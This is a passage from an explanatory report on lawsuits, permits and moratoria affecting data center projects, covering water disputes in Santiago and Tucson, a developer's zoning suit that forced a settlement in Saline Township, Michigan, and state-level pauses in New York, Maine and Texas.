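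In April 2026 Greystoke accepted that its environmental measures had to be made binding by a contract with the council, according to Foxglove's *Government concedes Woodlands data centre case* (2026). The announcement does not report that the court quashed the permission or anyone ordered a full assessment. Global Action Plan's *Landmark data centre case sets precedent for binding environmental protections* (2026) adds that residents still face a data center they do not want.

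Both groups call the outcome a precedent. It may influence other developers, but one developer's concession does not bind courts in later cases. It also shows developers how to avoid a full assessment, since binding promises can support a decision that none is needed. The public then gets enforceable limits but no study of the remaining effects.

Foxglove is preparing a similar challenge at Houghton Regis, north of London, where Central Bedfordshire Council approved two data center buildings on October 27, 2026, without a full environmental assessment. Amazon is expected to use the buildings. The council stands by its decision. The six-week deadline to file was about December 8, and Business Quarter reported on December 7 that Foxglove was still preparing the challenge.

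### What the time costs

Occam Edge's estimates for a 1 GW campus, scaled down to 330 MW, imply that a one-year delay would defer about $600 million of revenue for the Imperial County developer and $2.8 to 3.6 billion of sales for the companies selling the computing. These figures assume that the site would otherwise have been ready to open, but the county had not issued a grading permit, earthwork had not begun, and the developer was still fighting for water.

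At Iver, nine months passed between the approval and the developer's concession. Part of that time might have passed even without the challenge, because the developer had only outline permission and could not build until the council approved details such as the layout and appearance. Tritax Big Box REIT's *Planning consent secured for 107MW data centre*, a company announcement from July 2026, projects annual income equal to 9.3 percent of the cost of a nearby site in Slough. At that rate, each month of delay in finishing a building defers income to the landlord worth about 0.8 percent of the building's cost, or about 7 percent over nine months.

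A lawsuit can delay a data center even if the developer wins. Irish planners approved a data center near Ennis in 2024, but the litigation lasted until October 2026, when the Supreme Court refused to hear the opponents' appeal (The Irish Times, *Supreme Court rejects application to appeal plan for data centre in Ennis*, 2026). A prompt review might have taken less time.

### Exemptions and faster routes

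California exempted advanced manufacturing plants on industrial land from CEQA in 2025, but the law does not list data centers. State Senator Steve Padilla introduced several bills in 2026 that would tighten environmental rules for data centers, according to the June news report *Imperial County, CA leaders challenging million-square-foot data center*. By-right zoning has been the more useful exemption for developers in Imperial County. The county tried to suspend it with a moratorium, but a court ruled against the moratorium in September 2026 because the county had not shown a current and immediate threat (Dodd, *Imperial County judge rules on data center freeze*, 2026).

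Several other by-right applications were pending at the time. Judge Anderholt's ruling on the grading code gives their opponents an argument for a full review, although a trial court's decision does not bind other California judges.

In England, ministers have moved some decisions away from local councils. They directed data center campuses in Dartford (July 2026) and Norfolk (December 4) into the planning system for nationally significant infrastructure. The government will also make the final decision on a £9.5 billion data center at Stewartby, in Bedfordshire, Hutchinson reported in *Fears for local wildlife as £9.5bn Stewartby data centre bypasses local council control* (2026). These changes remove a council's power to refuse a project, but they do not exempt the project from environmental assessment. Foxglove and Global Action Plan want the government to require a full assessment for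 every large data center, which would end the argument over screening.

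## Disputes over water in Santiago and Tucson

Water was the main objection to data centers in Santiago, Chile, and Tucson, Arizona. In February 2024, an environmental court partly annulled the approval for Google's data center in Cerrillos, a district of Santiago. In August 2025, Tucson's city council refused to supply water to a campus called Project Blue. Both developers switched to air cooling. As of early December 2026, Project Blue is under construction, and Chile's environmental regulator has decided that Google's new design needs no review.

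### How cooling uses water

Developers often call a liquid-cooled data center "closed-loop" because its coolant circulates in a sealed loop and loses almost no water. The site can still consume a great deal of water if evaporative cooling towers remove the heat from that loop, but it evaporates almost none if the loop is cooled by air.

Evaporating a liter of water absorbs about 2.4 megajoules of heat, and a kilowatt-hour is 3.6 megajoules, so a cooling tower that removes all the heat by evaporation consumes about 1.5 liters per kilowatt-hour. Its intake is higher, perhaps 2 liters, because the operator has to flush out water in which minerals have built up. Average consumption is much lower, since many sites evaporate water only in hot weather or not at all. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centers directly consumed 66 billion liters in 2023 and used 176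 terawatt-hours of electricity, or just under 0.4 liters per kilowatt-hour.

A site whose computers draw a constant 100 MW uses 2.4 million kilowatt-hours a day. If it relied entirely on evaporation for cooling, it would consume 3.6 million liters of water a day, or 1.3 billion a year. At the 2023 average rate of water use, it would consume about 0.9 million liters a day. With air cooling, it would need water mainly to fill the cooling loop and supply the staff.

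Air cooling needs more electricity than cooling towers do. If a chiller moves five units of heat for each unit of electricity, which is plausible, removing 100 MW of heat takes 20 MW, while towers might need 5 MW for their fans and pumps. The difference is smaller over a full year because an air-cooled site can run only its fans in cool weather. Some of the extra electricity may come from power plants that evaporate water. But even if those plants used a liter per kilowatt-hour, 20 MW of chillers would account for less than half a million liters a day, so air cooling would still save most of the water.

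Evaporation works best in dry air, so it saves the most electricity in places like Santiago and Tucson, where water is often scarce.

### How Google got its approval in Santiago

Google's Chilean subsidiary applied in July 2019 to build two data center buildings in Cerrillos. The Associated Press (2024) valued the project at $200 million. The cooling towers would use groundwater from three wells on the site. The company already owned water rights elsewhere in the same aquifer, and Chile's water authority let it transfer those rights to the new wells.

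The authority had already restricted new pumping rights in the aquifer in 2005, because rain and rivers were not refilling it fast enough, and banned them entirely in November 2019. Neither measure cancelled existing rights or prevented their owners from moving them.

To estimate the effect on the aquifer, the company modeled 30 years of pumping at up to 169 liters a second. That is 14.6 million liters a day, about four times what the 100 MW example would consume with full evaporation. *Google cambia agua por aire para enfriar centro de datos en Chile* (Belaich, 2026) gives 169 liters a second as the amount the center would have used, but the court's judgment gives it as the maximum rate in the model. Actual use would probably have been lower.

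Chilean law lets a developer file a short environmental declaration instead of a full impact study if it can show that the project will have no significant effects. Google's subsidiary filed a declaration, but on January 31, 2020, the water authority wrote that a predicted 60-centimeter fall in the water level could be a significant effect, and that the company had not shown it could skip the full study.

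The environmental regulator asked for a clarification on February 4, and three days later the authority changed its position. Chile charges a fee on water rights that their owners do not use, and the authority found no record of anyone paying it on these rights since 2007. It inferred that the previous owners had been pumping all along, so the project would continue an existing use, but said it lacked the field data to confirm this. A regional commission approved the data center on February 24.

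### The residents' case and the 2024 ruling

The municipality of Cerrillos and a group of residents challenged the approval of Google's data center in court in late 2020. The court declined to suspend the approval during the case, so the lawsuit itself did not prevent Google from building.

The court had set a hearing for December 2, 2021, but both sides asked for a 90-day pause. On February 16, 2022, apparently during that pause, Google's subsidiary asked the environmental regulator whether it could replace the water towers with air-cooled chillers and stop using the wells. The regulator answered in June that the change needed no review. The municipality then withdrew its claim because the project would no longer use groundwater. All the residents except Claudia Fuentes Lizama also withdrew. The timing suggests that the parties negotiated, although the judgment does not mention it.

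Google's subsidiary argued that her claim about water no longer mattered. The environmental court disagreed on February 26, 2024 (Segundo Tribunal Ambiental, 2024). The regulator's answer had not amended the 2020 approval, so the company still had permission to build the water-cooled version.

The judges accepted that no law or regulation required an environmental assessment to consider climate change. They relied on the preventive and precautionary principles, under which officials should act before harm occurs and should not treat uncertainty as proof of safety. The judges reasoned that because the aquifer was so vulnerable, officials should have assessed the project under the worst likely conditions, including the drought that had affected central Chile for more than a decade.

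The court also found that the water authority had contradicted itself. In 2019 the authority told the company that owning water rights did not excuse it from studying the effects of using the water. But in February 2020 the authority concluded from the earlier use of those same rights that there would be no effects.

The court annulled part of the approval and sent the assessment back to an earlier stage so that officials could consider how climate change would affect the aquifer. It barred construction until they issued a supplementary approval. But it also told them to consider a possible change in the cooling system, which gave Google a way to finish the assessment with an air-cooled design.

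### Google's second attempt

Google instead announced on September 17, 2024, that it would abandon the 2020 approval and redesign the project from scratch with air cooling, according to Knobloch's *Potential environmental impact*.

Chile then changed its rules in Google's favor. In 2019, data centers were not a category of their own, and the project needed an environmental assessment because of its high-voltage connection. The government of Gabriel Boric later changed the requirements for power lines and raised the limit on stored fuel to 1,000 tonnes, according to *Solicitan a CIDH pedir explicaciones a Chile por cambiar regulaciones* (Roa Núñez, 2026). One campaigner dates the change to February 2026. In August, civil society groups asked the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights to demand an explanation from Chile. The petition was not a lawsuit against Google, and it did not stop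 the project.

Two of the groups opposing Google's planned data center in Cerrillos are OLCA, which monitors environmental conflicts in Latin America, and Mosacat, a local movement for water. In September they asked the regulator to require an environmental assessment with public participation (El Ciudadano, *OLCA und Mosacat fordern Umweltbewertung für Googles geplantes Rechenzentrum in Cerrillos*, 2026). The regulator refused in October, reasoning that the site's 44 diesel engines would serve only as backup, according to OhMyGeek!'s *Google evita la evaluación ambiental de su nuevo data center en Cerrillos* (2026).

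The objections have changed along with the design. El Ciudadano's *Organizaciones denunciaron impactos que tendría data center de Google en Cerrillos* (2026) reports that in November the groups told a committee of the regional council about noise, local heating and the risk of diesel leaking into the aquifer. They asked the regional government to pay for an independent study.

In October 2026 the regulator found that an air-cooled center at Cerrillos needed no assessment, which left Google roughly where it had been in June 2022. The four years between those dates are a poor measure of the delay the lawsuit caused, because Google did not have to stop building before the 2024 ruling and chose to start again afterward. The residents' clearest gain is that the current design would not use the aquifer's water, but the public has lost the formal assessment in which it could have raised the new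 objections.

### Tucson's refusal and the new cooling plan

The developer Beale Infrastructure is building Project Blue, a data center campus, on 290 acres southeast of Tucson. The site lay outside the city limits, and Beale wanted Tucson to annex it so that the city's utility would supply the water. Pima County had approved the rezoning and the sale of the land before the city council voted on annexation.

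Project Blue's original plan would have used 1,910 acre-feet of water a year (about 2.4 billion liters), starting with 440 in the first phase, according to a City of Tucson presentation (2025). The project's planned sites would together have become the utility's largest customer, News From The States reported. But the city's total demand was 108,000 acre-feet, and it had almost 75,000 more available under its existing supply designation. The project would have used less than 3 percent of that surplus.

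Beale Infrastructure (2025) had also offered to spend over $100 million to bring reclaimed water (treated wastewater) to the area through an 18-mile pipeline. Residents still objected to the water and power use. In August 2025 the council unanimously refused to annex the site or supply it.

Beale kept the site but proceeded under county jurisdiction. KGUN9, a local television station, reported that Beale promised an air-cooled design that would use water much as any other building does. A related company, Bobcat Tucson Water, acquired old groundwater rights and got state permits for two wells. The permits allow up to about 96 acre-feet a year for drinking water and fire suppression, which is 5 percent of the original demand.

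Beale's agreement with the utility Tucson Electric Power covers 286 MW. If the campus used all of that power around the clock, the wells could supply only about 0.05 liters per kilowatt-hour, around a thirtieth of what full evaporative cooling would need. With so little water now available, Beale would find it hard to return to its old design, though it could still try to buy more groundwater rights.

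Opponents' best-documented legal challenge concerns Project Blue's electricity agreement. The Arizona Corporation Commission, the elected body that regulates utilities, approved it 4–1 on December 3, 2025. Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, and the City of Tucson asked for a rehearing. Priest reported in *Arizona Corporation Commission silently rejects requests to reconsider Project Blue* that the commission let the requests lapse by taking no action within 20 days. The commission's staff had found that the agreement would not make the electricity supply less reliable.

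Mayes appealed to a state court in February 2026. The agreement lets the utility and Beale set rate schedules, and she argues that the state constitution gives that power only to the commission, according to *Attorney General Mayes Appeals Arizona Corporation Commission's Approval*, from the Arizona Attorney General's Office. If she wins, the parties could have to renegotiate the price or return to the commission. A win would not decide whether a data center belongs on the site or how much water it may use. The appeal still appears to be pending.

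*Regulators Keep TEP / Data Center Supply Agreement in Place* (Schutte, 2026) reported in January that the county's approvals also faced a court challenge. The challenge has not stopped construction.

| Date | Step | Type of action |
|---|---|---|
| Before August 2025 | County approves the rezoning and land sale | Political decision |
| August 2025 | City refuses annexation and water | Political decision |
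| December 2025 | Commission approves the electricity agreement | Regulatory decision |
| January 2026 | Rehearing requests lapse | Regulatory decision |
| February 2026 | Attorney general appeals | Lawsuit |
| By May 2026 | State approves two wells | Administrative permits |

The city has continued to enforce its refusal. On April 24, 2026, its utility revoked a construction water meter after finding that a contractor had used two acre-feet of city water at the site, according to Tucson Spotlight's *Tucson pulls water access from Project Blue data center*. Work continued, and by December Beale had cleared land and drilled the wells. Beale said the first phase could be finished by the end of 2028, according to Kunichoff's *Project Blue aims for 2028 finish as data center proposals multiply* (2026).

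### What changing the cooling costs

In both cities, objections over water led to a different cooling system but did not end the project. The cause is clearer in Tucson, because Beale announced the new design after losing access to city water. In Santiago, Google proposed air cooling two years before the ruling, while the lawsuit was pending. The suit probably influenced that decision, but Google might have had other reasons.

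Air cooling can also reduce how much computing a site can run on a fixed electricity supply. Under the assumptions in the 100 MW example, and ignoring other overheads, Project Blue's 286 MW could run about 272 MW of computers with evaporative cooling. With air cooling, it could run about 238 MW, or roughly one-eighth less, in the hottest hours, when the chillers work hardest. Beale could avoid part of this loss by running some computers more slowly on hot afternoons or by using chips that tolerate warmer coolant.

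This loss is likely to cost a developer much less than abandoning the site. A water objection is a greater threat if the developer cannot get enough electricity for air cooling or has already built cooling towers.

### Why American water law rarely blocks a data center

Water rights in the United States come mainly from state law. In most western states, the first person to put water to use gains a right that later users must respect and that the owner can often sell. In most eastern states, landowners may make reasonable use of water on or under their land, though large withdrawals often require a permit. Neither system usually requires a judgment on whether a data center is a good use of water. A neighbor who sues generally has to show harm to their own supply, which is difficult if the data center is air-cooled and pumps little.

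In Arizona, a developer can buy older groundwater rights in places that restrict new pumping. A 1980 statute limited new wells in areas where people were pumping too much, including Tucson, but it preserved existing rights. Owners can sell some of these rights separately from the land, and with state approval, the buyer can pump from a new well elsewhere in the same area.

For Project Blue, the state checked that the rights were valid and that the wells met its technical rules. Under one rule, an industrial well may lower the water in neighboring wells by no more than 10 feet over five years. Kathleen Ferris, a water researcher who helped draft the 1980 law, told This Is Tucson that a developer can exceed this limit if it makes up for the harm, for example by paying the neighbors. Arizona's requirement to prove a 100-year water supply applies to housing subdivisions, so it did not cover Project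 Blue.

Chile's water law gave the Cerrillos residents little more help than Arizona's gave opponents in Tucson. Google's subsidiary owned valid rights to an overused aquifer and moved them to a new site, just as Bobcat Tucson Water did. The residents won because Chilean environmental law required a separate study of the pumping's effects. Opponents in California can make a similar argument under the state's environmental review law, but Arizona's well permits involved no comparably broad assessment.

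Many American data centers buy water from a city utility that already has the rights to it, so the developer needs only a connection or a supply contract. Opponents can try to persuade elected officials not to sign, as they did in Tucson. Once officials have signed, a court will normally review only whether they had the authority to sign and followed the required procedure, as in zoning cases. A city can more freely refuse a customer outside its limits than one inside its service area, where a utility usually has a duty to serve.

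### Secrecy and public-records suits

Residents often have to argue about water without knowing who will use it or how much. Local officials sign nondisclosure agreements with developers, and companies may claim their water use is a trade secret. During the debate over Project Blue, Tucson's city manager said he did not know which company would operate the campus.

Pima County changed its rules in September 2025 so that new secrecy agreements would expire, but older ones stayed in force (Ferguson, 2026, *Another secret data center*). A year later, journalists obtained details of another proposal, on 160 acres near the town of Sahuarita, through a public-records request to the county and without suing (Ferguson, 2026, *What is Project Gravel?*).

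The best-known lawsuit over a data center's water records took place in The Dalles, Oregon, a small city where Google has several data centers. *The Oregonian* newspaper asked the city how much water Google used. The city refused to say, calling the figures a trade secret, and the county's district attorney ordered it to release them. In 2021 the city sued the newspaper to overturn that order.

The city dropped the case in December 2022 and released the records. Google's data centers had used about 355 million gallons (1.3 billion liters) in 2021, more than a quarter of all the water used in the city and about as much as the 100 MW example would evaporate in a year. The disclosure came too late to influence the city council, which had approved a water agreement for two more Google data centers in November 2021, while the lawsuit was pending.

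## Lawsuits by developers and business groups against communities

Developers and business groups also sue, either to build a data center that officials refused or to strike down a local limit. Their biggest success is in Saline Township, Michigan, where a court approved a project that officials had refused, within five weeks of a lawsuit filed in September 2025. The site should draw 1.4 GW for OpenAI and Oracle. In three other cases in 2026, in Texas, Tennessee and Wisconsin, judges ruled against the developers or businesses that sued.

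### The refusal in Saline Township

Saline Township is a farming community of 2,277 people near Ann Arbor. In July 2025 Related Digital, a developer founded by the real estate firm Related Companies, applied to rezone 575 acres of farmland there. It asked for a conditional rezoning, which would have limited the land to a data center and attached enforceable conditions. The planning commission rejected the application, and on September 10 the township board voted 4–1 against it. According to Planet Detroit (2025), the treasurer, Jennifer Zink, said the project conflicted with the township's master plan and that emergency services were not prepared for it.

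Two days later, the landowners and a company affiliated with Related Digital sued in county court. Zink said the developer had told the board it would walk away if the vote went against it, according to The Saline Post's *Embattled Saline Township Board on the Data Center*.

The plaintiffs argued that the township's zoning unlawfully excluded data centers, that the refusal was arbitrary, and that it violated their right to due process (The Sun Times News, 2025). The township's lawyers worried most about the first claim.

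### Exclusionary zoning

The term "exclusionary zoning" usually describes rules that keep poorer people out of wealthy areas. In Michigan, it also applies when a local government unreasonably shuts out a lawful land use, including an industrial one. The *Michigan Zoning Enabling Act* (2006) bars zoning ordinances and decisions from totally prohibiting a land use for which there is a "demonstrated need" in the community or the surrounding area, unless the use is unlawful or the community has no appropriate location for it.

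The plaintiffs' best evidence was the township's zoning map, which assigned no land to an industrial category that would permit a data center. The township's plan for future land use did not set any aside either. Inside Climate News' *Data Center Developer Takes a Small Michigan Farming Community to Court* reported that the plaintiffs called the category "mere window dressing" in their complaint. They cited a 1974 opinion that a zoning category attached to no land is invalid on its face, but it was a concurring opinion, which does not bind later courts.

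David Landry, a lawyer who represented the township on behalf of its insurer, told residents that the need for a data center might be judged for Washtenaw County as a whole. He also said it was hard to disprove exclusionary zoning unless a project would severely affect local infrastructure, according to Planet Detroit (2025).

The township could have argued that it had no appropriate location for so large a project. The plaintiffs had said in their complaint that suitable sites in the township were limited, "if any", apart from their own land. The township could also have disputed the need, since an AI data center does not have to be in a particular county to serve its customers. The case settled before a court considered either argument.

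Michigan courts usually presume that a board's zoning decision is valid, but that presumption is weaker if a township excludes data centers completely. A township with some industrial land can argue that it allows them elsewhere. Fred Lucas, Saline's attorney, said other communities might therefore be better able to resist.

### Why the township settled

Saline Township could barely afford to fight the lawsuit, let alone lose it. Its estimated income for fiscal 2026 was about $1.39 million (Sheldon, 2026, *Saline Twp Adopts Budget, Reviews Data Center, Road Projects*). Lucas told The Sun Times News that the township's insurance covered zoning litigation only up to $500,000, including legal fees. Prince William County spent $1.72 million on the Digital Gateway litigation, more than Saline Township's annual income.

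The plaintiffs' lawyer also warned that the complaint might later include a claim for damages. Lucas told residents that a court had recently ordered a township in northern Michigan to pay $50 million in a zoning dispute. He called such an outcome "rare, but it's not impossible". For Saline Township, $50 million would be 36 years of income, or about $22,000 per resident.

Lucas was apparently referring to an award to a group of wineries in Peninsula Township. Losses would have been harder to prove for Saline's landowners, who had only a rejected application, than for the wineries, which were already in business. But even a much smaller award could have forced a tax increase, a risk that Trustee Tom Hammond gave as a reason for settling.

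The board had other reasons to think that winning would achieve little. The owners had withdrawn the land from a state farmland preservation program, so Lucas expected them to sell it for housing if the data center plan failed. He also pointed out that public universities are exempt from local zoning. If the developer partnered with one, the township might get a data center anyway, without tax revenue or control over the site.

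On October 1 the board voted 4–1 to settle. James Marion, the township supervisor, voted against settling and told Inside Climate News that he would have dealt with a loss in court if it came.

The developer had much more money than the township but less time. By February 2026 the project had paid the utility DTE Energy a nonrefundable deposit of $40 million, about 29 times the township's annual income. Occam Edge's estimate of the revenue a developer defers through delay, scaled up to 1.4 GW, is about $210 million a month. At that rate, the settlement's one-time payments of $14 million equal two days of deferred revenue. Resident Tim Bruneau argued that the township should have asked for significantly more or refused to settle. Judging by these figures, the developer could probably have paid more.

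Another resident asked why the board had not let the deadline for signing pass. Several board members replied that Oracle might have left but the landowners would still have sued. According to Inside Climate News, the threatened damages claim belonged to the landowners. They did not need to open a data center quickly, so the township could not avoid the claim by waiting for the developer to leave.

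### What the consent judgment allowed

A consent judgment is a settlement that the parties negotiate and a judge signs, which makes it a court order. If one side breaks its terms, the judge can impose a fine or another remedy. The judgment also binds later boards, so Saline Township would still have to follow it after electing a new board. In Prince William County, by contrast, the election of a new chair helped prevent a second vote on the Digital Gateway.

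The court entered the judgment on October 15, 2025. It allows a data center on 250 of the 575 acres and protects about 200 acres as farmland, wetlands and open space. The developer accepted several limits and obligations:

- $8 million for fire services, $4 million for farmland preservation and $2 million for community projects;
- a noise limit of 55 decibels;
- no use of water for cooling;
- money to dismantle the facility if it closes;
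- no sale to a tax-exempt entity.

The last term reduces the risk that a university would take over the site. The developer had promised air cooling and a fund for dismantling before the lawsuit, but the judgment made those promises enforceable.

Later in October, OpenAI, Oracle and Related Digital announced that the campus would be part of Stargate, the program by OpenAI and its partners to build AI data centers in the United States. The announcement brought Stargate's planned capacity to more than 8 GW, according to Reuters. Saline's 1.4 GW would be about a sixth of that. Michigan Public's *Saline Township data center* (2026) reported that the site would draw about a quarter of DTE's current peak capacity.

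The expected investment has grown to $56 billion, including $40 billion that Oracle will spend to equip the buildings, according to Daily Press' *Saline data center brings out bigwigs* (2026). Oracle (2026) said on June 1 that the first of three data center buildings was nearly complete. The developers expect to finish construction at the end of 2027 and start operations in early 2028.

### Residents' attempts to reopen the deal

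Michigan voters can petition for a referendum on a rezoning that their board has approved, as residents of nearby Augusta Township could. Saline's board refused the rezoning and then settled through a consent judgment, which Lucas said voters cannot overturn, The Sun Times News (2025) reported. Residents therefore had less power than if the board had approved the rezoning.

On January 14, 2026, the board rezoned the site from agricultural to industrial, a decision that voters could seemingly challenge. Two weeks later it changed the zoning back. Landry said this made the map consistent with the judgment, since a court cannot order a township to zone land in a particular way. ClickOnDetroit's *Saline Township residents frustrated after zoning vote blocks referendum* (2026) reported that the reversal effectively prevented a referendum. The data center could still go ahead on the land, even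 though it was again zoned agricultural.

Kathryn Haushalter, who lives 256 yards from the planned data center, tried to have the judgment set aside. In December 2025 she asked to join the closed case, and she made three arguments:

- The board had approved the settlement in a closed session, in breach of Michigan's Open Meetings Act.
- It had never voted in public on the final wording.
- The judgment amounted to a conditional rezoning, which the township's own ordinance prohibited.

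Judge Julia Owdziej denied Haushalter's request on February 20, 2026. She held that Haushalter had no right to join a closed case and had waited too long, Planet Detroit reported. The minutes suggested that the board had voted in closed session, but the judge relied on a video that showed it voting in public. The developers' lawyer told her that $2 billion of specialized equipment was already on order.

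Haushalter asked the judge to reconsider, arguing that Michigan courts allow people to join a case after judgment and that the law gave her at least 60 days to file (Sheldon, 2026, *Saline Twp. Resident Appeals Denial Of Her Suit To Intervene*). Her request did not stop construction. She and other residents had also sued the township on January 28 over a hearing and a newspaper notice that they said the law required.

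Some of these claims resemble the one that ended the Digital Gateway. But the Virginia plaintiffs challenged a county's vote within 30 days, while Haushalter had to persuade a court to reopen a judgment it had entered two months before she filed.

The most recent dispute is over a tax break that the township approved in July 2026, which was much smaller than the one a company behind the project had proposed (Michigan Public, 2026). A resident and her attorney then asked the State Tax Commission to stop it, arguing that the township had skipped required steps (Michigan Advance, *In bid to stop Saline Data Center tax break, an attorney argues*, 2026). If they succeed, the project will cost its backers more, but the backers will still have permission to build it.

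### Hood County: no automatic approval

Texas law treats some development applications as approved if officials miss the deadline to act on them. Developers of two proposed data centers in Hood County, southwest of Fort Worth, claimed in a lawsuit that their concept plan had been approved this way. District Judge Bryan Bufkin dismissed the lawsuit in July 2026, according to KTTZ's *Hood County judge dismisses lawsuit seeking automatic approval of proposed data centers* (2026).

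The developers have appealed to the state's Second Court of Appeals. Texas Policy Research's *The Hood County Data Center Lawsuit* describes the ruling as mainly about procedure and statutory wording, and not as a sweeping expansion of county power.

The ruling lets the county continue reviewing the two projects but does not reject them. The county also cannot easily keep data centers out in general. Its attorney, Matt Mills, told commissioners that state law does not allow counties to pause development, and they did not approve a proposed moratorium, according to FOX 4's *Hood County moves ahead with data center construction despite resident concerns*.

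The commissioners can approve or reject individual plans, and have done both. Texas Scorecard's *Hood County Rejects Data Center Concept Plan* (2026) reported that in February 2026 they voted 3–2 to reject Pacifico Energy's plan for more than 560 acres, after the local water utility refused to serve it. They conditionally approved Comanche Circle, which KERA News (2026) describes as a 2,100-acre campus.

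### Tennessee: a moratorium survives for now

In October 2026 a federal judge in Tennessee dismissed a developer's challenge to a local moratorium on data centers. The judge found that the lawsuit was inconsistent about which kind of property interest the developer claimed, according to Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit*. A developer who argues that a moratorium violates the US Constitution usually has to identify a property right that the moratorium took away. That right could be ownership of the land or an entitlement to a permit, and a court may protect the two differently.

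The judge dismissed the case without prejudice, so the developer can correct the complaint and sue again. The moratorium remains in force, but the dismissal does not establish that it is lawful. Even a lawful moratorium only postpones projects unless officials extend it or adopt permanent limits before it ends.

### Port Washington: voters get a say on future projects

Port Washington, Wisconsin, is the site of another Stargate data center. Opposition to that project led voters to pass an ordinance requiring their approval for future development projects. A regional chamber of commerce sued to block it, but in October 2026 a judge sided with the city and the citizen group behind the ordinance (Miston, 2026, *Port Washington data center, judge upholds voter approval ordinance*).

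The ordinance does not stop the data center that prompted it. Later developers could still build in the city, but they would have to persuade voters as well as officials. Voter approval is harder to arrange in private than a deal with a city council, and a developer cannot reach a settlement with voters after they reject a project.

### When a lawsuit works without a ruling

These three defeats are weak evidence that developers usually lose. Local governments that expect to lose, or cannot afford to litigate, tend to settle or repeal their limits before a judge rules. The cases that reach a decision are therefore more likely to involve a government with a good defense or enough money to litigate.

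In May 2026, Hill County, Texas, adopted a one-year moratorium on new data centers. The developer RCM Hill sued in federal court, arguing that the county had no authority to impose it. The company said it had spent more than 16 months and nearly $1 million on its project. On June 4, about a month after adopting the moratorium, the commissioners voted unanimously to repeal it. County leaders said they wanted to protect taxpayers from liability, according to KERA News' *Hill County drops data center moratorium after lawsuit, adopts new review requirements* (2026).

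Hill County replaced its moratorium with a new approval procedure, according to K&L Gates' *Facing a Federal Lawsuit, Hill County Repeals Blanket Pause* (2026), so developers must still pass a local review. The lawsuit may have corrected a legal error, since Hood County's attorney had told that county's commissioners that Texas counties lack the power to impose a moratorium.

A threat to sue can work even if the legal claim is weak, because the community risks much more than the developer. If Saline Township had faced a 5 percent chance of a $50 million judgment, its expected loss would have been $2.5 million, almost two years of income, before legal fees. A developer that loses pays its lawyers and can look for another site. A statewide moratorium, which some legislators have proposed, would at least move this risk from townships to the state.

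TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* reported in August 2026 that AI companies were increasingly responding to local opposition with lawsuits. That month, local leaders elsewhere in Michigan also said they were powerless to stop data centers (Figueroa Nogueira, 2026, *Residents and officials feeling powerless in Michigan data center fights*). It is unknown how many communities have approved a project, or never adopted a limit, because they feared a lawsuit.

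The University of Michigan threatened to sue Ypsilanti Township, a few miles from Saline, over a 365-day moratorium on supplying water to data centers. The university is involved in a planned data center for nuclear weapons research and called the moratorium unlawful discrimination, 404 Media reported. Township leaders promised to keep fighting.

Raeden Acquisitions and Cal Realty sued the city of Gibraltar, south of Detroit, in federal court in August 2026, claiming that a one-year moratorium had unlawfully halted their application (Petrus, 2026, *Data center developer sues Gibraltar, claiming moratorium unlawfully halted project*). They want to build a 100 MW data center on the site of a former steel mill, so Gibraltar cannot argue, as Saline did, that the project would consume farmland.

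## Moratoria and faster federal permits

While these cases were in court, governments changed some of the rules at issue. In 2026 the governors of New York and Oregon paused state environmental permits for data centers, and the number of local moratoria rose above 100. The Trump administration tried to speed up federal permits and to let developers build more before they get an air permit. It has not overridden local zoning, which is still the most common subject of litigation, and would probably need an act of Congress to do so.

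### New York's one-year pause

New York became the first state with a moratorium on data centers on July 14, 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order 62. The order covers new or expanded data centers that use, or could use, at least 50 MW. The state's Department of Environmental Conservation must set aside most permit applications for these data centers unless the applications were complete by July 14, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers*. Data centers used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care are exempt.

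The pause lasts while the state prepares a generic environmental impact statement, which studies data centers as a class rather than individually. The Department of Public Service is writing the statement and must hold a public hearing on it, according to Hodgson Russ' *Governor Hochul Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium in the U.S.* Quartz (2026) reported that the pause can last at most a year, so it should end by mid-July 2027.

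Hochul relied on her authority over state agencies and on the state's existing environmental-review law. She did not change any statute, which limits what the order can do. Local governments can still rezone land and issue their own permits, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026) stresses that the order is not a blanket ban on construction. Pausing only incomplete applications is also legally cautious, because the time limit for a permit decision in New York generally starts when an application is complete. The affected developers therefore can't easily argue that the state missed a deadline.

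On June 4, the legislature passed a broader pause, the Responsible Data Center Development Act, by 44 to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*. The act would also stop certain permits for one year, but its threshold is 20 MW. Hochul's office called the bill complicated. Dalban (2026) reported in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* that on December 2 the bill had still not reached her desk.

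For now, the order makes some lawsuits by opponents unnecessary, because a covered project with an incomplete application cannot get a new state environmental permit. The order also suspends the review of individual projects. Opponents can still sue over a rezoning.

After the pause, environmental-review suits may become harder to win. Under New York's rules, a project that stays within the conditions of a generic environmental impact statement may need no further study. Opponents would then have to challenge the generic statement or show that the project has effects the statement did not cover.

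Developers may now have a claim that a governor cannot suspend permitting without the legislature. That claim will be much weaker if Hochul signs the act.

The pause could affect a large amount of planned computing. DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) notes that nearly 12 GW of data center requests were waiting for a grid connection in May 2026, more than 8 GW of which had joined the queue in 2025. But many such requests never lead to a building, and the Associated Press (2026) reported that New York had not yet attracted the largest data centers, so the pause has probably delayed plans more than construction.

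### Maine's veto, and pauses in Texas and Oregon

Maine nearly became the first state to impose a moratorium on large data centers. Its legislature passed LD 307, which would have blocked data centers of more than 20 MW until November 2027, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill on April 24, 2026, according to the Rockefeller Institute of Government's *Updates on the Cloud*. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* explains that Mills objected to the lack of an exemption for one project with strong community support. Without a moratorium, opponents in Maine must still contest data centers one at a time.

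On August 3, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit and paused new grid connections for data centers until the state's main grid operator completes it. McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* lists this among the strongest state measures. The pause doesn't restrict land use or pollution, so a developer with its own gas turbines might be able to continue, but it would need air permits. The order could therefore lead to more disputes like the one in Southaven.

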